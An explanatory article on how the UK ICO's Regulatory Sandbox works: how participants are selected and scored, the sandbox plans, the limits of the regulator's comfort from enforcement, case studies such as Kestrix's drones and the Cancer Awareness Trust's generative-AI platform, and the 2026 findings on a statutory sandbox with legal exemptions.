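# How the UK ICO Regulatory Sandbox works: selection, sandbox plans, protection from enforcement and exit reports

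## What is the sandbox, and how are its participants chosen?

The Regulatory Sandbox is a free service run by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator. The ICO opened it in 2019 to advise selected organisations while they develop products and services that use personal data in new ways. Participants have included Heathrow Airport, Meta, three police forces, charities and small start-ups. Their projects include facial recognition at boarding gates and a smartglasses app for people with dementia.

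The regulator oversees how organisations use and protect personal data and also regulates under freedom of information law. Until 30 September 2026, all of its statutory powers belonged to a single office-holder, the Information Commissioner. On that day, its functions passed to the Information Commission, a corporate body whose executive and non-executive members are collectively responsible for decisions. The transfer changes neither the regulator's role nor its powers, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The sandbox's published rules predate the transfer, so they refer to the ICO.

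The regulator mainly applies the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018. Both govern the "processing" of personal data, which means almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person, including storing it. A controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor processes it on the controller's behalf. Organisations that make those decisions together are joint controllers. Before any processing likely to put people at high risk, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written account of the risks and how it will reduce them. New products often fit these categories badly. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021), its account of the pilot, describes participants who could not easily tell controllers from processors in long supply chains, and others who assumed that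 encrypting data had made it anonymous.

The sandbox lets an organisation work through such problems before launch. A dedicated team advises it on how the law applies to one real project, consults specialists elsewhere in the regulator, and helps it build protections into the design. In return, the ICO sees new technology early and gets material for its guidance.

Participants in the ICO's sandbox provide their own IT infrastructure, according to *The Guide to the Sandbox*. The ICO does not offer an isolated environment for running untested code, which is what "sandbox" usually means in software. In an earlier version of the guide, the ICO also said it would not supply test data, advise on where to get it, fund its purchase, or deal with other regulators on a participant's behalf. A place in the sandbox is not approval of the product and does not remove any legal duty.

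### From a fixed pilot to rolling entry

The ICO called for views on a data protection sandbox in autumn 2018 and published its analysis of the replies that November. In January the ICO (2019) issued a discussion paper on how the scheme might work and said that it hoped to take applications from the end of April. Applications opened earlier, on 29 March, and closed at noon on 24 May, according to Inside Global Tech's *ICO opens beta phase of privacy regulatory sandbox* (2019).

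The regulator was looking for ten organisations, according to DataIQ's *ICO seeks firms to take part in new regulatory sandbox*. The ICO (2019) counted 64 applications four days after the deadline, though its 2021 review gave 65, so fewer than one in six applicants were accepted. Applicants had to show that their product used personal data innovatively, would bring the public a demonstrable benefit, and raised a difficult or "grey area" question of data protection law. The ten chosen included public bodies (the Greater London Authority, NHS Digital and the housing ministry), large companies (Heathrow and Novartis) and smaller technology firms such as Onfido, which wanted to find and reduce bias in the machine-learning models behind remote identity checks.

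After the pilot, the ICO changed how it admits organisations. Some applicants had complained that the form gave no guidance on length or content, and some wanted the team to screen candidates before they spent time on a full application. The ICO responded by adding a short preliminary stage, the expression of interest. It also replaced the cohort model, in which a set number of organisations enter and leave over the same period, with what it calls a "roll on roll off" model. A new project now joins when it fits the current priorities and the team has room. When the service reopened in 2020, the ICO had around five places, which it offered first come, first served, with a waiting list for other successful applicants.

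The regulator has combined rolling entry with deadlines. In October the ICO (2023) asked organisations that wanted to enter in 2024 to submit expressions of interest by 31 December 2023. The 2024 version of the ICO's *The Guide to the Sandbox* described the rolling model but also set a deadline of 30 November for a start by the end of that year. The later guide has no closing date and says that the team considers expressions of interest as they arrive and may put successful applicants on a waiting list once its places are full.

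The sandbox has few places. The ICO's *Latest news* log and *Current projects* page together show at least seven projects entering in 2024, two in September 2025 and one in February 2026. The true figures may be a little higher, because the log omits at least one entrant listed on the projects page.

### Who may apply

The main condition is that the product has not yet launched, or that the organisation expects to scale up the product's processing significantly. This condition is in clause 1.3 of the terms and conditions, which the ICO attaches to its letter of acceptance. The participant must not process personal data for the product in a live environment, except for a pilot, internal development, or testing and demonstration. It must tell the ICO in advance about any pilot or test that involves personal data, and keep the ICO up to date on its scope.

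The ICO's guidance for applicants is stricter in one place. *Who can enter the Sandbox?* rules out any product that already processes personal information. Yet *Who can apply to the Sandbox?* welcomes projects at any stage from proof of concept to "the scaling of existing developments", and allows an exception for some product testing. These statements are hard to reconcile. A company planning to greatly extend a live service would satisfy clause 1.3 but be excluded under *Who can enter the Sandbox?*

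In practice, the ICO seems to follow the terms more closely than the guidance. Yoti, which estimates people's ages, entered the sandbox to explore extending its existing technology to children between six and twelve, according to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Insights Report 2024* (2024). But applicants read the guidance long before they see the terms, so some organisations with a legitimate scaling project may rule themselves out.

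The ordinary law applies when testing involves personal data. The earlier guide allowed participants to use either real customer data or invented data, and recommended invented data because it carries no risk to anyone. Participants had to complete a DPIA before any test on real data that was likely to create a high risk. The ICO also advised applicants to work out where the data would come from before they submitted anything.

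The sandbox team advises only on UK law, including the UK GDPR, the Data Protection Act 2018 and, for matters such as cookies and electronic marketing, the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003. Participants may apply the advice to their product only so far as they offer it in the United Kingdom. The team does not advise on the EU GDPR, so a company that plans to launch in both the UK and the EU gets advice only for its UK launch.

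Organisations of any size in the private, public or voluntary sector may apply if they can show that their idea is practically feasible. An applicant can be a controller, a processor, or a developer that will have no data protection role once another organisation uses the product. Novartis was such a developer in the pilot, where it designed a digital tool for the NHS to run.

A group must choose a lead organisation, which completes the expression of interest and takes responsibility for the other members' contributions and their compliance with the terms. The homelessness charity Crisis led a consortium that included local authorities' homelessness services. The ICO has no formal relationship with the other members, and under clause 1.13 the lead must indemnify the ICO against claims that those members or other third parties bring over the sandbox.

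Former participants may return with a new project. The ICO is unlikely to accept one that closely resembles an earlier project, whoever ran it, because the public would gain little from a repeat. It does accept projects that build on earlier ones. For example, the Gambling Commission used the sandbox to examine a "single customer view", which would combine different operators' data on a gambler to spot signs of harm. The Betting and Gaming Council, an industry body, later entered the sandbox to work on a trial of the idea.

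### From expression of interest to full application

In the expression of interest, applicants describe their product in plain English, including what personal data it processes and why, what it outputs, and how it improves on existing products. They name the focus area it falls under, their expected role under data protection law, if known, and the help they want, such as answers to particular legal questions or support with a DPIA. They also give their timetable, and may ask to defer entry until they have the staff to take part. The ICO asks applicants to highlight commercially sensitive passages in yellow because freedom of information law could oblige it to disclose the form.

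The sandbox team reviews every submission. According to the ICO's assessment guidance, it invites organisations with innovative projects in a current focus area to an engagement call. On the call, staff ask about the expected public benefit and the specific problems the organisation wants help with, and explain what each side can expect of the other. The ICO then invites some applicants to apply in full. It releases the application form only after a successful call, but anyone can read the scoring criteria beforehand.

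The organisation must submit evidence of its claims with the full application, and someone senior, such as a director or data protection officer, must confirm that it has authority to apply. The earlier guide also required it to disclose any other regulation that covered the product, and the ICO reserved the right to check compliance with the relevant regulators.

According to the expression of interest form, entry is expected six to eight weeks after submission. The 2023 round took longer. Its window opened on 4 October, but the ICO planned to review submissions only in January and to invite formal applications from 8 February, so an organisation that submitted on the first day could expect to wait about four months before starting the full form.

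### How the ICO scores applications

The ICO assesses a full application mainly on whether the project fits a key area of focus, how innovative it is, and whether it could bring the public a demonstrable benefit. It then considers whether it has the staff and expertise to help, and whether the applicant's proposed sandbox plan (the programme of work for its time in the scheme) is viable.

The ICO defines innovation as applying new knowledge to the production of goods and services. It accepts projects that use such knowledge to make an existing product more effective or extend its scale, so an innovation does not need a new goal.

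The ICO defines public benefit just as broadly. In *Assessing applications to the Sandbox*, it commits not to rank one kind of benefit, such as better health, above another, such as better personal finances. A back-office system can qualify if the applicant shows how the gain reaches the public, for example through efficiency savings. The ICO considers both breadth (how many people benefit) and depth (how much each person benefits), and gives a large benefit to a few people the same weight as a small benefit to many.

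The scale appears in a separate document, the ICO's *Sandbox assessment criteria indicators*. It runs from 1 to 4 and covers innovation, public benefit and the viability of the plan. In condensed form:

| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Plainly reworks an existing approach; little or no comparison with others | Some innovation is likely; some comparison with existing approaches | Clear innovation; specific and well-evidenced comparisons | Clear and probably transformative innovation; equally strong comparisons |
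| Public benefit | Benefits only the applicant; little or no attempt to quantify breadth or depth | Some wider benefit is likely; a reasonable attempt to quantify it | Clear and significant benefit; effective evidence | Substantial, probably transformative benefit; compelling evidence |
| Plan viability | Activities out of scope, unrealistic timescales, weak handling of risk or a deficient exit plan | Activities in scope; timescales need slight revision; clear risk controls and exit plan | Well-planned activities; applicant understands the risks to people and to delivery | Evidence that advanced risk controls work; a "failsafe" exit plan |

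A score of 1 for innovation or public benefit apparently leads to automatic refusal, while a weak plan counts against an applicant without ruling it out. The ICO's guidance applies the rule to a 1 in "either of the above criteria", a phrase that comes after the passages on innovation and public benefit but before the one on the plan. This reading would make sense, since the ICO and the applicant rework the plan together after acceptance. The ICO does not score fit with a focus area. The indicators include no pass mark or weighting, so an applicant that scores 2 throughout cannot tell from them whether it is likely to succeed.

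The ICO will not accept even a good project if it cannot feasibly provide the resources needed, and it may delay a project's start until a current participant leaves. It welcomes engagements of around eight weeks as much as longer ones, up to 12 months. It also checks for conflicts of interest, such as an applicant that employs former ICO staff or has family ties to the sandbox team or assessment panel, and decides case by case whether to add safeguards.

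Applicants to the 2019 pilot had to show that their project fell in a grey area of the law, which the current criteria do not require. Legal difficulty still matters informally, since the engagement call covers the problems the applicant wants help with, but the ICO scores applications on novelty and benefit.

### The focus areas and how they have changed

For the pilot, the ICO kept its areas of interest broad to avoid limiting demand. Afterwards, it decided to narrow them in line with its strategy and revise them periodically.

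The sandbox reopened in November 2020 with two areas of focus. The first was the Age Appropriate Design Code, often called the Children's code, which sets standards for online services that children are likely to use. The code had come into force that September with a 12-month transition period, and the ICO wanted to work with innovators on practical problems such as how to tell a child what a connected toy with no screen does with personal data. The second was data sharing, especially in health, central government, finance, education and law enforcement. The ICO hoped to show that data protection law is not a barrier to proportionate sharing.

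In mid-2021 the ICO kept data sharing as a focus area and added innovative technologies, giving privacy-enhancing technologies and distributed ledgers as examples. Privacy-enhancing technologies, such as computing on encrypted data, let organisations use or share information while revealing less about individuals. Distributed ledgers are records shared across many computers, which makes it hard to identify the controller. By the time new projects joined from the autumn 2023 call, the focus areas had become emerging technologies, biometrics and exceptional innovations. In July 2024 the ICO announced that it would keep the list in line with the latest edition of Tech Horizons, its report on technologies that may raise new privacy questions.

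The later list, in the ICO's *Our current areas of focus for the Regulatory Sandbox*, covers 15 emerging technologies, with descriptions from those reports. They include neurotechnologies, genomics, quantum computing, connected transport, commercial drones and central bank digital currencies. Biometrics no longer has its own heading. Several entries involve AI, including next-generation search and the detection of synthetic media. The most direct example is personalised AI, which the ICO describes as customising large language models to a user's search patterns, preferences and characteristics.

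A project that uses none of the 15 listed technologies can still apply as an exceptional innovation, but it must meet a higher standard. The ICO wants evidence that such a project is likely to be transformative, a word its scoring indicators use for a 4 on innovation. An applicant with a listed technology can avoid automatic refusal with a 2. The change in focus from legal problems to technologies therefore matters most to organisations with ordinary tools and hard legal questions. For example, Crisis and its partners entered in 2022 to share data about homeless people across a county. A similar group today would have to present its project as exceptional or identify an emerging technology in it.

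It is less clear how strictly the team applies the list. The Children's code is not on the current list, but the log still includes recent projects involving children. The two most recent entries whose titles mention children or young people are Tribela, a social media platform that joined in September 2025, and Zebbingo, which joined in February 2026 with a project on child-centred AI. The log does not record which heading either project qualified under.

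The ICO's updates to its list of wanted projects are more accurately described as "periodic", its own word in 2021, than as annual. The guide invites applicants to see which projects the ICO wants "this year", but the dates fit an annual list only roughly. The first revision after November 2020 came within nine months, and the ICO dates it to July 2021 in one place and August in another. The log has an entry for new areas in September 2022 but doesn't name them, so the set that the ICO used after the 2023 call may be a year older than the call. The 15-technology list is later than July 2024, when biometrics was still a separate area, but the log has no entry for its introduction.

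The sandbox may change further. The ICO (2026) told the Prime Minister in a January letter that it had secured money from the government's Regulatory Innovation Office for feasibility and design work, including work to identify improvements to the existing sandbox. It announced no new entry rules then, and none were introduced when the Information Commission was created in September. However, the projects page carries a notice that the guidance is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025.

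## What happens between acceptance and exit?

A successful applicant signs a copy of the entry letter to accept the sandbox's terms and conditions and to let the ICO make the applicant's participation public. Either side can still withdraw, for example if they cannot agree on a feasible plan.

### Agreeing the plan

Organisations may defer their entry, so work does not always start straight after acceptance. According to an older version of the ICO's guide, a member of the sandbox team aims to contact the organisation two weeks before the agreed date to check that it is ready.

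Once the organisation signs the letter, the ICO assigns it a named contact, who handles all communication about the plan and arranges a planning meeting. The ICO may first ask the organisation to complete a data protection checklist, which it uses only to tailor the plan. At the meeting, the ICO and the organisation discuss the product, how well the organisation understands data protection law, the legal problems it wants help with, and the tasks they will carry out together.

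The entry letter gives the ICO and the participant up to one month to agree the plan. The older guide instead allows four weeks from the first meeting, which may come some time after the letter. At least one plan took almost three months. The ICO accepted Kestrix, a start-up that uses drone images to measure heat loss from buildings, on 28 March 2024. Its plan was signed off on 25 June, according to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2025) on the company.

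Participants seem to like the planning stage. Thirteen of the 14 organisations in the ICO's 2024 review gave feedback on it, scoring it 9.7 out of 10 on average. The ICO collected those scores itself, from organisations it was about to advise.

### What the plan contains

Under clause 4.2 of the terms, the sandbox plan may set limits on any test, outcome measures, reporting requirements, safeguards, milestones and the length of the participant's stay. The participant must meet every obligation in the plan and satisfy the ICO at regular review meetings that it is on course to do so by the agreed dates. The ICO can add obligations later if it reasonably considers them necessary.

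The ICO decides case by case which safeguards a project needs. It may, for instance, require the participant to tell people about a test or to arrange compensation for anyone who loses out because of it. A participant that fails to put the safeguards in place risks removal from the sandbox, formal enforcement action, or both.

A sandbox plan can change when the project changes. West Yorkshire Police used the sandbox to develop a machine-learning tool that predicts whether a domestic abuse incident will lead to serious harm within a year. Under the original plan, the ICO would receive regular updates on a shadow pilot. According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2025) on the project, the force then replaced the shadow pilot with a trial deployment. The ICO's role changed to advising on preparations for the trial, including how to test for bias and interpret the results.

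The ICO also makes an exit plan a condition of entry, to protect the people whose data is involved. Each participant must write one and get the ICO's written approval. The plan sets out how to close the project down at any point with the least harm to those people, and the participant must follow it whenever participation ends, whether on schedule or early. The terms do not list what the plan must cover. Without a plan, a pilot that stops suddenly could leave an organisation holding sensitive data it no longer has any reason to keep.

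### How the work is done

Projects often begin with a data map, which records what personal data a product will use, where the data comes from and who receives it. FlyingBinary, which was developing an online service for patients with conditions such as eating disorders, listed each item of data with its source and purpose. With the team's help, it used the map to identify other information that might count as personal data, such as the web addresses and content its app would scan.

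The ICO and the participant then hold workshops, often on a single objective in the plan. At a workshop with Kestrix in June 2024, ICO staff asked whether the drones could fly higher and so capture less detail about people. Kestrix later raised the altitude from 30 to 60 metres. The ICO may ask for preparatory material before a workshop and will not confirm the date until it receives material of a reasonable standard. It may treat two failures to provide this as a material breach of the terms.

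The team also comments on documents, especially successive drafts of the DPIA. In its second draft, Kestrix planned to keep its drones away from sites such as schools, parks and playgrounds. The ICO advised it to add hospitals, GP surgeries, family planning clinics and places of worship.

Much of this advice comes as informal steers, the team's non-binding views on how data protection law applies to the project. For example, the Department for Education was building an app that lets students share their education records with colleges, and asked whether it could rely on the same legal ground as for its existing process for sharing records. According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2025) on the department, the ICO thought it could, and that a deciding factor was whether the app was more intrusive than the existing process.

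The ICO bases its steers on what the participant has told it and on its understanding of UK data protection law at the time. It undertakes to use reasonable skill and care, but in clause 1.6 it warns participants not to treat the advice as a full examination or audit. The sandbox team will not identify every risk or breach, even when it raises problems that the participant had not mentioned. For example, it told the Department for Education that the app was sending Google a measure of how long each learner kept a screen open, which might reveal special educational needs.

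The ICO also does not necessarily test what participants tell it. Kestrix thought that flying at 60 metres made people harder to identify while keeping enough detail for its heat models, but the ICO did not verify this. Sometimes the team cannot give a clear answer. Kestrix wanted to know whether it needed an extra legal condition in case its drones accidentally photographed signs of someone's health or politics. The ICO said it could not be certain without fully understanding the scale of the pilot and its possible effect on people. It told Kestrix to minimise the risk and to take independent legal advice if in doubt.

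### The Cancer Awareness Trust's AI platform

The Cancer Awareness Trust, a charity that joined in April 2024, planned a free website that would use generative AI to answer questions about cancer. For each question, the software would search a library of material from health institutions and charities, then pass the relevant documents to a commercially available AI model, which would write the answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to make answers more accurate by basing them on trusted sources. Anyone could use the core service without an account. A personalised service, planned for later, would store details such as a user's cancer stage, ethnicity and treatment history.

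The plan had four objectives, according to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2026) on the charity:

- map the route of personal data through the platform and establish who was responsible for it
- consider the legal grounds for using the data, including health data
- develop an ethical framework for using generative AI in a health setting, supported by a DPIA
- explore ways to anonymise data so that others could use it for analysis and research

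The data map indicated that the charity would keep control of the personal data on the platform. If the charity later shared any of that data with other charities, each would be a separate controller, and they would need a data sharing agreement.

The second objective was harder. Organisations need one of six "lawful bases" to use personal data under the UK GDPR. For the core service, the ICO and the charity ruled out two because the charity would have no contract with users and no public task set by law. Consent looked impractical because people might ask questions on behalf of a child or another relative. The best candidate was "legitimate interests", which requires an organisation to weigh its purpose against the effect on people. It might suit a service that did not store queries, but the charity would have to write a careful assessment and tell users about their right to object. For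 the personalised service, the charity might ask for consent when users opened an account. However, some users would be vulnerable, and consent might not be freely given if users had to give it to get access.

Health data also needs a second legal condition. Explicit consent raised the same problems, so the ICO and the charity considered conditions for work of substantial public interest, such as supporting people with a particular medical condition. To use one, the charity would have to show why it could not reasonably obtain explicit consent. The ICO advised against assuming one condition would cover the whole platform. If the charity wanted to tailor support to a user's religion, for example, the conditions for health data would probably not apply.

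The free-text box caused problems under several objectives. Users could enter far more information than the service needed, including details about their own or other people's health. The ICO recommended controls to stop the platform keeping unnecessary data, including in its logs and analytics. The ICO and the participant also discussed filters that would remove or mask personal details before the system stored them.

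Even without accounts, users could also be identified from the free text they typed, their IP addresses or their location data. The ICO concluded that full anonymisation is hard to guarantee, particularly when an organisation uses the data to improve its service. The charity might have to rely for a time on pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details while someone keeps the information needed to reverse the process. Pseudonymised data is still personal data, so data protection law still applies. Before sharing any findings, the charity would need to consider whether a determined outsider could identify anyone in the data.

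The charity submitted two drafts of its DPIA. The first identified high risks, including biased answers, users misunderstanding the service, and the gradual use of data for new purposes. The second described the data flows and safeguards more clearly and set out plans to collect less data. It still needed work on data-sharing governance, anonymisation, and how the charity would choose, review and update the material in its library. The last gap was serious because the platform's accuracy depended largely on that library.

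Before publishing its report in March 2026, the ICO learned that the charity had gone into liquidation, so it wrote mainly about lessons for other organisations. It did not say why the charity had failed or whether the exit plan was used. Clause 1.8 requires participants to tell the ICO promptly about any change in funding that might stop them completing their plan. The ICO's 2026 list of former participants describes the platform as a tool that "will enable everyone to navigate cancer" and does not mention the liquidation.

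### How long participants stay

In its guidance, the ICO welcomes stays as short as eight weeks and sets a maximum of 12 months. It intended the same limit for the 2019 pilot, but the pandemic caused delays, and the last of the nine participants to finish left in March 2021.

Recent stays also look longer than the guidance allows. The table takes entry dates from the ICO's news log and exit dates from its 2025 and 2026 exit lists. Neither list includes the Metropolitan Police, whose project uses genetic genealogy in investigations, although the 2026 list records another participant's exit in March 2026.

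| Participant | Listed entry | Listed exit | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Education | November 2023 | May 2025 | 18 |
| West Yorkshire Police | March 2024 | November 2025 | 20 |
| Kestrix | April 2024 | May 2025 | 13 |
| Cancer Awareness Trust | April 2024 | March 2026 | 23 |
| Eclipse Digital Solutions and Geutebruck | May 2024 | November 2025 | 18 |
| Meta | July 2024 | September 2025 | 14 |
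| Metropolitan Police | July 2024 | None listed by March 2026 | At least 20 |

The entry and exit dates in the ICO's log overstate how long the work takes. The Department for Education's listed dates are 18 months apart because they are the months of its acceptance and its report. The work itself took about 12 months, from January 2024 to January 2025. The log is also inconsistent. The ICO accepted West Yorkshire Police at the end of January 2024 but listed its entry as March, when work began. A long gap between listed dates therefore does not prove that a participant exceeded its term. The plan sets the term, and the terms and conditions do not say that it starts on acceptance.

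West Yorkshire Police's sandbox work lasted about 16 months, until July 2025, exceeding the 12-month maximum in the guidance. The terms allow this because they don't include that maximum. If a participant has not met its obligations when its term ends, clause 5.2 lets the ICO either end the stay or extend it, with no limit on the length of an extension. The decision is entirely at the ICO's discretion, though the ICO promises to act reasonably and to consider any circumstances that caused the delay.

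None of the seven projects in the table lasted close to eight weeks, based on their listed dates. An organisation that wants only a short engagement may be welcome, but these dates suggest that eight weeks is not typical.

### Suspension and early removal

Either side can end participation at any time, without giving a reason, by giving two weeks' written notice. If the ICO considers that a participant is not cooperating enough, it can also suspend the participant until the participant has dealt with the ICO's concerns.

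The ICO can remove a participant immediately for a conflict of interest or for a material or repeated breach of the plan or the terms. If the breach can be put right, the participant has 15 days to do so. The ICO can also remove a participant immediately for conduct that it reasonably considers contrary to the public interest or likely to damage its reputation, such as deliberately withholding information or taking an important step with the product without telling the ICO.

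A participant can lose its place without doing anything wrong. The ICO may suspend or remove a participant if the sandbox has harmful or unexpected consequences for the ICO, applicants or the people whose data is involved. If the ICO closes the sandbox, all participation ends immediately. The terms provide no internal appeal against these decisions.

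## How far does participation protect an organisation from enforcement?

Participants have some protection, which the ICO calls "comfort from enforcement" and sets out in the entry letter. If a participant inadvertently breaks data protection law while developing or testing its product in the sandbox, this "will not immediately lead to enforcement action". The ICO undertakes to talk to the participant and establish the facts before deciding whether to act.

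The undertaking delays enforcement without ruling it out. However, the ICO expects that action is unlikely to be appropriate if the participant:

- tried to identify risks and reduce them
- reports any actual or potential breach of data protection law to the ICO immediately
- has acted on any steers the ICO gave it during participation
- stops the processing in question
- deals with the ICO's concerns promptly and satisfactorily

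The letter joins these conditions with "and", so a participant should assume that it needs to meet all five. The ICO does not explain how it would treat a participant that met only four. It also does not define "inadvertently". The word plainly covers a coding error and excludes a decision to ignore a known duty. It is less clear whether it covers a doubtful reading of the law adopted in good faith, which is likely in a scheme for novel products.

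The comfort applies only to the product in the sandbox. According to the guide, the sandbox team does not look for problems in the rest of the organisation. If it comes across a reportable breach there, it tells the organisation to report it in the usual way.

The guide is also more reassuring than the letter. In the guide, the ICO says it is "very unlikely" to take enforcement action over a reportable breach if the participant is meeting the terms of its entry letter. A participant should not rely on that wording, because under clause 11.5 the letter and the attached terms are the whole agreement, and the participant accepts that it has not relied on anything else the ICO told it.

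### What the comfort does not cover

Data protection law still applies in full. For example, the participant must be able to respond when people exercise their rights over their data. If it fails to put in place safeguards the ICO has required, it may lose its comfort from enforcement.

The ICO's advice does not bind the ICO. Under clause 1.11, it may later take a different position, for instance because of new information, a court judgment or a change in its policy. But it promises to have regard to the views it expressed in the sandbox when it considers any action. Its advice does not bind the courts either, and they may read the law differently.

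Other regulators can still act, and the ICO may give them information from the sandbox. Clause 7.5 allows the ICO to share even confidential material where this helps it carry out its own functions or meet a legal obligation. A company that tells the sandbox team about a problem therefore cannot assume the information will stay within the team.

Customers and other third parties keep their rights, so someone whose data a pilot exposes can still complain to the ICO or claim compensation in court. Even if the organisation had followed the ICO's advice, it could not normally recover that compensation from the ICO, which excludes liability for its feedback, including for negligence, as far as the law allows.

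The comfort from enforcement covers breaches during the sandbox period. If the ICO looks at the product again after a participant leaves, it will take the earlier cooperation into account when deciding what action, if any, is appropriate. The ICO may act on problems it discovered through the sandbox, so disclosing them carries some risk. But it is more likely to act if it learns that the participant withheld information that would have made a material difference to its assessment.

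### Are participants free to ignore a steer?

Under clause 1.10, participants need not comply with the ICO's feedback. Yet acting on the ICO's steers is one of the five conditions that make enforcement unlikely. The two provisions are compatible, but together they leave participants less free to disregard feedback than clause 1.10 suggests.

Participants must obey the law, and a steer is only the ICO's view of it. A company that rejects a steer, perhaps on its own lawyers' advice, does not break the terms. It has done nothing wrong if its reading of the law is correct, but otherwise it has broken the law after a warning, and the ICO would have to consider using its powers.

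The ICO's advice to Kestrix to keep its drones away from hospitals shows how this might work. Kestrix could have refused, but if a drone had then unlawfully captured images of patients outside a hospital, the company would have struggled to show that it had acted on the ICO's steers.

A steer can also become compulsory if the ICO makes it one of the participant's obligations. A participant that then ignores it breaches the agreement and may lose its place in the sandbox. A participant that disagrees with a steer would therefore be wise to check whether the ICO regards it as advice or a requirement, and to record its reasons for departing from it.

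### A leak, reported and concealed

Suppose a start-up in the sandbox is piloting an app that helps people practise speaking after a stroke. A configuration error lets anyone on the internet open 200 volunteers' recordings for a weekend.

In one version of events, an engineer finds the error on Monday morning. The company closes the folder, pauses the pilot and tells its sandbox contact the same day. It also files a formal breach report, noting that the product is in the sandbox. The UK GDPR requires all organisations, including participants, to report serious leaks within 72 hours, but the entry letter asks participants to tell the ICO about any breach immediately. The company had identified unauthorised access as a risk in its DPIA and restricted who could open the files. It had also followed a steer to delete recordings after a week, so the leak exposed fewer of them. It answers the ICO's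 questions and corrects its settings before restarting. On these facts it meets all five conditions and enforcement is unlikely, although the volunteers could still seek compensation.

In the other version, the company closes the folder and tells nobody. Four months after it leaves the sandbox, a volunteer finds out and complains to the ICO. The leak was still accidental, but by choosing to hide it the company has missed the 72-hour deadline, which is itself a breach of the law, and broken its agreement to be open with the ICO. It can no longer count on a discussion before any action, because the ICO promises one to organisations that are engaging with it as participants. Its time in the sandbox might count against it, since the ICO assessed the app without knowing that it had exposed health data. If the ICO had found out during the pilot, it could also have ended the company's participation.

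### The statement of regulatory comfort

The 2019 pilot offered a second assurance with a confusingly similar name. Participants could ask for a "statement of regulatory comfort" when they left. The ICO would state that it had found no indication, based on the information provided in the sandbox, that the product would infringe data protection law, according to Inside Global Tech (2019).

On entry, participants received comfort from enforcement, which concerned how the ICO would respond to an accidental breach during development. The statement of regulatory comfort gave the ICO's view of the product itself, so it would have been more useful to a company trying to reassure customers or investors. The ICO would say only that it had seen no sign of a problem in what the participant had shown it, so the statement did not certify compliance.

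It is unclear whether the ICO still offers these statements. Its terms in July 2026 do not mention them, and the 2024 version of the guide describes only comfort from enforcement in its explanation of what successful applicants receive. The ICO's *Sandbox beta review* also omits them from its non-exhaustive list of benefits. None of these documents records a decision to withdraw the statement, and nothing in the terms prevents the ICO from issuing one. Applicants should not count on one unless the ICO confirms it.

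Clause 8.3 of the current terms forbids a former participant from suggesting that the ICO has accepted a product as compliant because it went through the sandbox. However, the ICO gives some views on compliance in its published exit reports.

### Why the ICO cannot waive the law

The ICO can offer comfort from enforcement because it has discretion over when to use its powers, but it has no general power to suspend duties that Parliament has imposed. Before the sandbox opened, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2018), a think tank, noted in its response to the ICO's consultation that the law did not explicitly provide for a sandbox, though it thought the ICO could overcome the difficulties.

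The comfort covers only inadvertent breaches, so it is little help to a company that knows its test would break the law. The company can redesign the test or use invented data, but it cannot lawfully run the original test, however carefully it protects the people involved.

The ICO first proposed to go further through enforcement policy. Duball (2025) reports in *New ICO regulatory commitments aim to support economic progress* that in March 2025 the ICO announced an "experimentation regime". This would give organisations assurance against enforcement of certain requirements, starting with the consent rules for advertising models that protect privacy. Sherif Malak, a partner at the law firm Shoosmiths, told Duball that the ICO's measures could only stretch existing law and that some fundamental questions might need a legislature.

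By January 2026 the ICO was describing the regime as a "time-limited derogation", or temporary exemption from specific legal requirements. The ICO (2026) told ministers that this could allow real-world tests of emerging technologies that data protection rules did not then permit. It planned to give the government options for changing the law.

### The July 2026 findings

The ICO published its reports on a "statutory regulatory sandbox" on 30 July 2026. The scheme would let companies test AI and other emerging technologies under time-limited exemptions from selected data protection rules. The ICO concluded that the scheme was feasible but would need an Act of Parliament, with safeguards for the ICO's independence and individuals' rights, according to MLex's *Sandbox to test AI uses is only feasible with new legislation* (2026).

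UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox* reports two limits that the ICO identified in existing sandboxes. Organisations cannot easily use live personal information in cases that push the boundaries of data protection principles. Sandboxes also leave little room for problems where several regulators must balance different risks, as might happen with a medical product that is safer if it collects more data.

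The ICO estimated that about 36 organisations would use the scheme through 2040, according to *UK data-law exemptions for AI could bring significant benefits, regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026). If the scheme opened in 2027, that would be fewer than three a year, whereas the existing sandbox admitted at least seven projects in 2024. The ICO still thought the benefits could be significant, but with so few users, that conclusion depends heavily on a handful of very successful projects or on tests that lead to changes in the law for everyone.

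The scheme's success could depend on public attitudes, since its tests would use real people's data. The ICO commissioned a citizens' jury, a group of members of the public who consider an issue and give their views. In January 2026, the ICO expected the jury's report by mid-February. In July it concluded that people must be able to support innovations without fearing for their rights. UKTN's account includes that conclusion but not the jury's verdict, so it does not show which exemptions, if any, the jurors would accept.

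The ICO also promised to make its existing sandbox faster and give participants clearer outputs and conclusions, which it can do without waiting for Parliament.

### The case for exemptions and the case against

The main argument for exemptions is that some useful products may need testing on real data in ways that current law forbids. An exemption would make such a test lawful and give the company more certainty than a promise about enforcement. It could also produce evidence about whether a rule is necessary. More broadly, the government argues that slow regulation has weakened the UK's competitiveness and points to faster progress on market pilots in countries such as the US and Singapore, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers* quotes the government's claim that schemes in Singapore and Canada have raised investor confidence and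 brought products to market sooner. Those examples support sandboxes in general, but they are weaker evidence that a country should relax data protection law in particular.

An exemption would put individuals at greater risk than the present sandbox does. Comfort from enforcement restrains only the ICO, so a person harmed by a test can still rely on the law in court. An exemption could remove the legal duty that the person's claim depends on. Their remaining protection would depend on safeguards such as telling people about a test, letting them refuse to take part, and compensating them if it went wrong.

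Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, has criticised leniency on similar grounds. Its briefing *DUA Bill*, on the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, opposed a clause that it believed would push the new regulator towards condoning breaches. The group argued that an innovation is new but not necessarily desirable, and that strong data protection is what makes innovation beneficial. Its argument was about the regulator's general duties, but it applies with more force to a scheme that would suspend some of the rules.

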